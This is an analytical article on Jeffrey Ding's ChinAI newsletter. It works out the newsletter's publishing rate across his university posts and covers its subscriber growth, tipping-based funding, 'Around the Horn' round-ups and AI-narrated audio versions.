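A notice on CSET's website, *A Critique of Health Codes as the Digital Leviathan* (2022), dates issue #203 to 14 November 2022, during Ding's first term at George Washington. Ding published #269 on 10 June 2024, 66 issues and 82 weeks later. That is 0.80 issues a week, or about 42 a year. The same calculation gives the other rates below.

| Post | Issues compared | Issues | Weeks | Issue rate |
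|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | #10 (May 2018) to #94 (May 2020) | 84 | 100–109 | 0.77–0.84 |
| Mainly Stanford | #94 (May 2020) to #203 (14 November 2022) | 109 | 128–132 | 0.82–0.85 |
| George Washington | #203 (14 November 2022) to #269 (10 June 2024) | 66 | 82 | 0.80 |
| George Washington | #269 (10 June 2024) to #350 (9 March 2026) | 81 | 91 | 0.89 |
| George Washington | #350 (9 March 2026) to #372 (24 August 2026) | 22 | 24 | 0.92 |

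The first two rates are ranges because only the months of issues #10 and #94 are known. About a fifth of the "mainly Stanford" period falls before Ding's first fellowship or after his second, so the rate for his time at Stanford could be slightly higher or lower.

Ding has published ChinAI at a steady rate, equivalent to 40 to 48 issues a year in every period, and the highest rates are the most recent. Official biographies call the newsletter "weekly", as Ding did when he spoke to the McKinsey Global Institute in 2021, but this slightly exaggerates its frequency during all three of his university posts. His own "(sometimes) weekly" is more accurate, though he does not seem to have slowed down after adopting it. He published between 0.76 and 0.95 issues a week from August 2019 to May 2020, compared with 0.73 to 0.84 before that.

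ChinAI may have appeared slightly less often for a short time when Ding became a professor. He published 42 issues in the 54 weeks between #203 and #245, *Around the Horn (13th edition)*, which came out on 27 November 2023. That is 0.78 a week, or about three fewer issues a year than in the Stanford period. Preparing new courses could easily explain the dip, but so could a long holiday. His pace then recovered, with 24 issues in the 28 weeks to June 2024.

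Ding's issue numbers nearly match the total he sent out. Reletter, a newsletter directory, counted 364 issues around the start of June 2026, when the latest it listed was #360. Most of the difference may be podcast episodes that he published without a number in 2019.

### Skipped weeks

Ding usually publishes on Mondays, and most of the gaps that can be dated are a single missed Monday. He sent nothing on 2 September 2024 (Labor Day in the United States), 30 December 2024 or 30 March 2026. In the week of Memorial Day 2026, he published his criticism of Anthropic on Tuesday instead.

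The holidays probably explain the two gaps in 2024. The 12 weeks Ding missed in just over a year in 2022 and 2023 are harder to explain. They could have been scattered or could include one long break. He explained only the earlier slowdown, at Oxford, which he attributed to neck pain.

### Subscribers

ChinAI had more than 4,000 subscribers when Ding testified in Washington in 2019, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. In spring 2022, near the end of his time at Stanford, he announced that it had passed 10,000. The commission put the number at more than 12,000 when he testified again in February 2023, and his biography at ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, put it at more than 14,000 that June. There seems to be no later public total.

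ChinAI gained its first 4,000 subscribers in little more than a year, about 6,000 over the next three years, and another 4,000 in roughly the year after that. The faster growth in that last period coincided with both Ding's move to George Washington and the surge of interest in AI after ChatGPT's release. About half of the last 4,000 joined between February and June 2023, several months after Ding changed jobs but while interest in ChatGPT was still growing fast.

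Even that estimate is rough, because "more than 12,000" and "more than 14,000" are rounded down. The gain over those four months could have been from just over 1,000 to almost 3,000. Stanford's effect is even harder to isolate, because the period between the 2019 and 2022 totals also includes more than a year at Oxford. If anything, the early growth suggests that the later employers don't deserve much credit, since Ding attracted thousands of readers as a graduate student, before he had a university post in the United States.

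The identity of these readers is less certain than their number. According to the 2023 biographies, they include the field's "leading policymakers, scholars, and journalists", but Ding probably wrote that description himself. There is a little independent evidence from CSET, which posted a notice on its website when Ding recommended its report on China's AI workforce in #203. CSET probably thought the newsletter reached influential people, though Ding was a former fellow there and the notice may have been partly a courtesy.

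### Who pays

Ding gives the newsletter away and asks readers who can afford it to contribute. He calls this a "tipping model" and compares it to those of the Guardian newspaper and Wikipedia. In issue #61, in August 2019, he told readers that paying subscribers would support access for everyone. By November, when he had passed 100 paying subscribers, he had added that they would also support "compensation for awesome ChinAI contributors". He was still using this wording in August 2026.

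The number of paying subscribers had risen to more than 180 by spring 2022, less than 2% of the total. That low share is unsurprising, since payment unlocks almost nothing. At a plausible $50 a year each, they would have brought in about $9,000 before fees, enough to pay for some translations but not to replace a salary. Reletter put the number only at "hundreds" in June 2026, so Ding probably still depended on his university for a living.

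Ding offers paying readers small extras. In 2019 he promised them a document that grouped all his translations by subject. In 2026 he gave their votes more weight when readers chose an article for him to translate. But everyone receives the same issues, so he can skip a week without depriving anyone of an article they bought, which helps someone with a demanding job.

The paid contributors mattered most in 2019. Ding could not have written issue #73 from Oxford without the contributor who attended the Beijing conference and translated its slides. Contributors are much less visible in later issues, and Ding still translated long articles himself as a professor. In issue #372, *China's Overhyped Embodied AI Sector* (2026), he mentions translating an earlier investigation by the Chinese business publication LatePost, then presents another.

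That issue also suggests why his job and the newsletter compete less than they might. When Ding gives talks arguing that China is slow to put AI to use, he writes, "there's always that guy in the audience" who asks about its lead in robots. Ding dedicated #372 to that questioner. In the LatePost article he translated for it, an investment banker recalls a demonstration at a company valued at more than 20 billion yuan, where a robot still had not finished folding a towel after 15 minutes. Ding needed an answer for his talks anyway, and the translation gave him one he could also send to subscribers.

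### "Around the Horn"

Some weeks Ding replaces the full translation with short previews of ten recent Chinese articles, and readers vote for the one they want him to translate the following week. He calls these issues "Around the Horn", after a sports discussion programme on the American channel ESPN.

In issue #365, from around the beginning of July 2026, each preview has a few sentences on the article and a note about its publisher. One article reports that owners return almost 30% of some companion robots. Another is about the food delivery company Meituan, which had trained a trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese chips. Ding used that preview to correct reports that DeepSeek had already done the same. A third covers Doubao, a chatbot that lost 6 million monthly users after introducing a paid version, while some remaining users wanted the price to go up. Two readers voted in the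 comments, and both chose the companion robot article and an essay on the political power of American AI companies as their top two.

The votes can shape the next issue. In late November 2024, the ten articles in the 17th round-up included one claiming that Chinese open-source models had overtaken foreign ones. That claim became the title of the next issue, #291.

Ding began publishing these round-ups more often in autumn 2024, about two years after he became a professor. The 13th was #245, in November 2023, and the next three (#256, #269 and #283) came 11 to 14 issues apart. Since then he has published one roughly every seven to ten issues, including four between January and July 2026 (#342, #350, #358 and #365).

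It is unclear how often they appeared before that. Ding published the first twelve before issue #245, an average of about one in twenty issues if he used the format from the beginning. If he introduced it later, he may have used it nearly as often at Stanford as he did in 2024.

The round-ups also account for much of the recent rise in the issue rate. Nine of the 81 issues between #269 and #350 were round-ups, and without them the rate falls from 0.89 to 0.79. From #203 to #269 there were at least three, and excluding them lowers the rate from 0.80 to 0.77 or less. So Ding was publishing full-length features only slightly more often than before, if at all.

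In issue #326, *Around the Horn (21st episode)*, Ding wrote that the round-ups in many ways reflect "the whole purpose of ChinAI", which is to get people reading what informed Chinese people read and write. He still has to search his usual sources and summarise ten articles, but he doesn't have to produce a long translation. That saves him considerable work when the alternative is something like the 10,000-character essay on Palantir, which would come to perhaps 6,000 or 7,000 words in English.

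### The audio versions

Subscribers can also listen to ChinAI through AI narrations published by Type III Audio, a company that turns articles into podcasts. Its feed shows that it recorded four issues from April and May 2026 on the days they came out. The three most recent recordings last between six and nine minutes. One of these is a round-up that lasts seven and a half minutes, so round-ups save Ding work without being much shorter for the audience.

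The narrations probably began around the summer of 2023, since Podm8, a podcast directory, listed 88 episodes two years later. Ding was by then at George Washington, but a company produces the recordings automatically, so they would have added little to his workload. He advertised them in a single line at the end of issue #328, *The Cold Reality for Chinese AI Start-ups*.

Ding had tried a more demanding kind of podcast at Oxford. He hosted it himself and released at least three episodes between September and December 2019. His guests included Eric Drexler, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, who discussed a report on superintelligence, and Valentin Weber, an Oxford doctoral student in cybersecurity. Ding had to find guests, read their work and interview them while he was already cutting back on translation.
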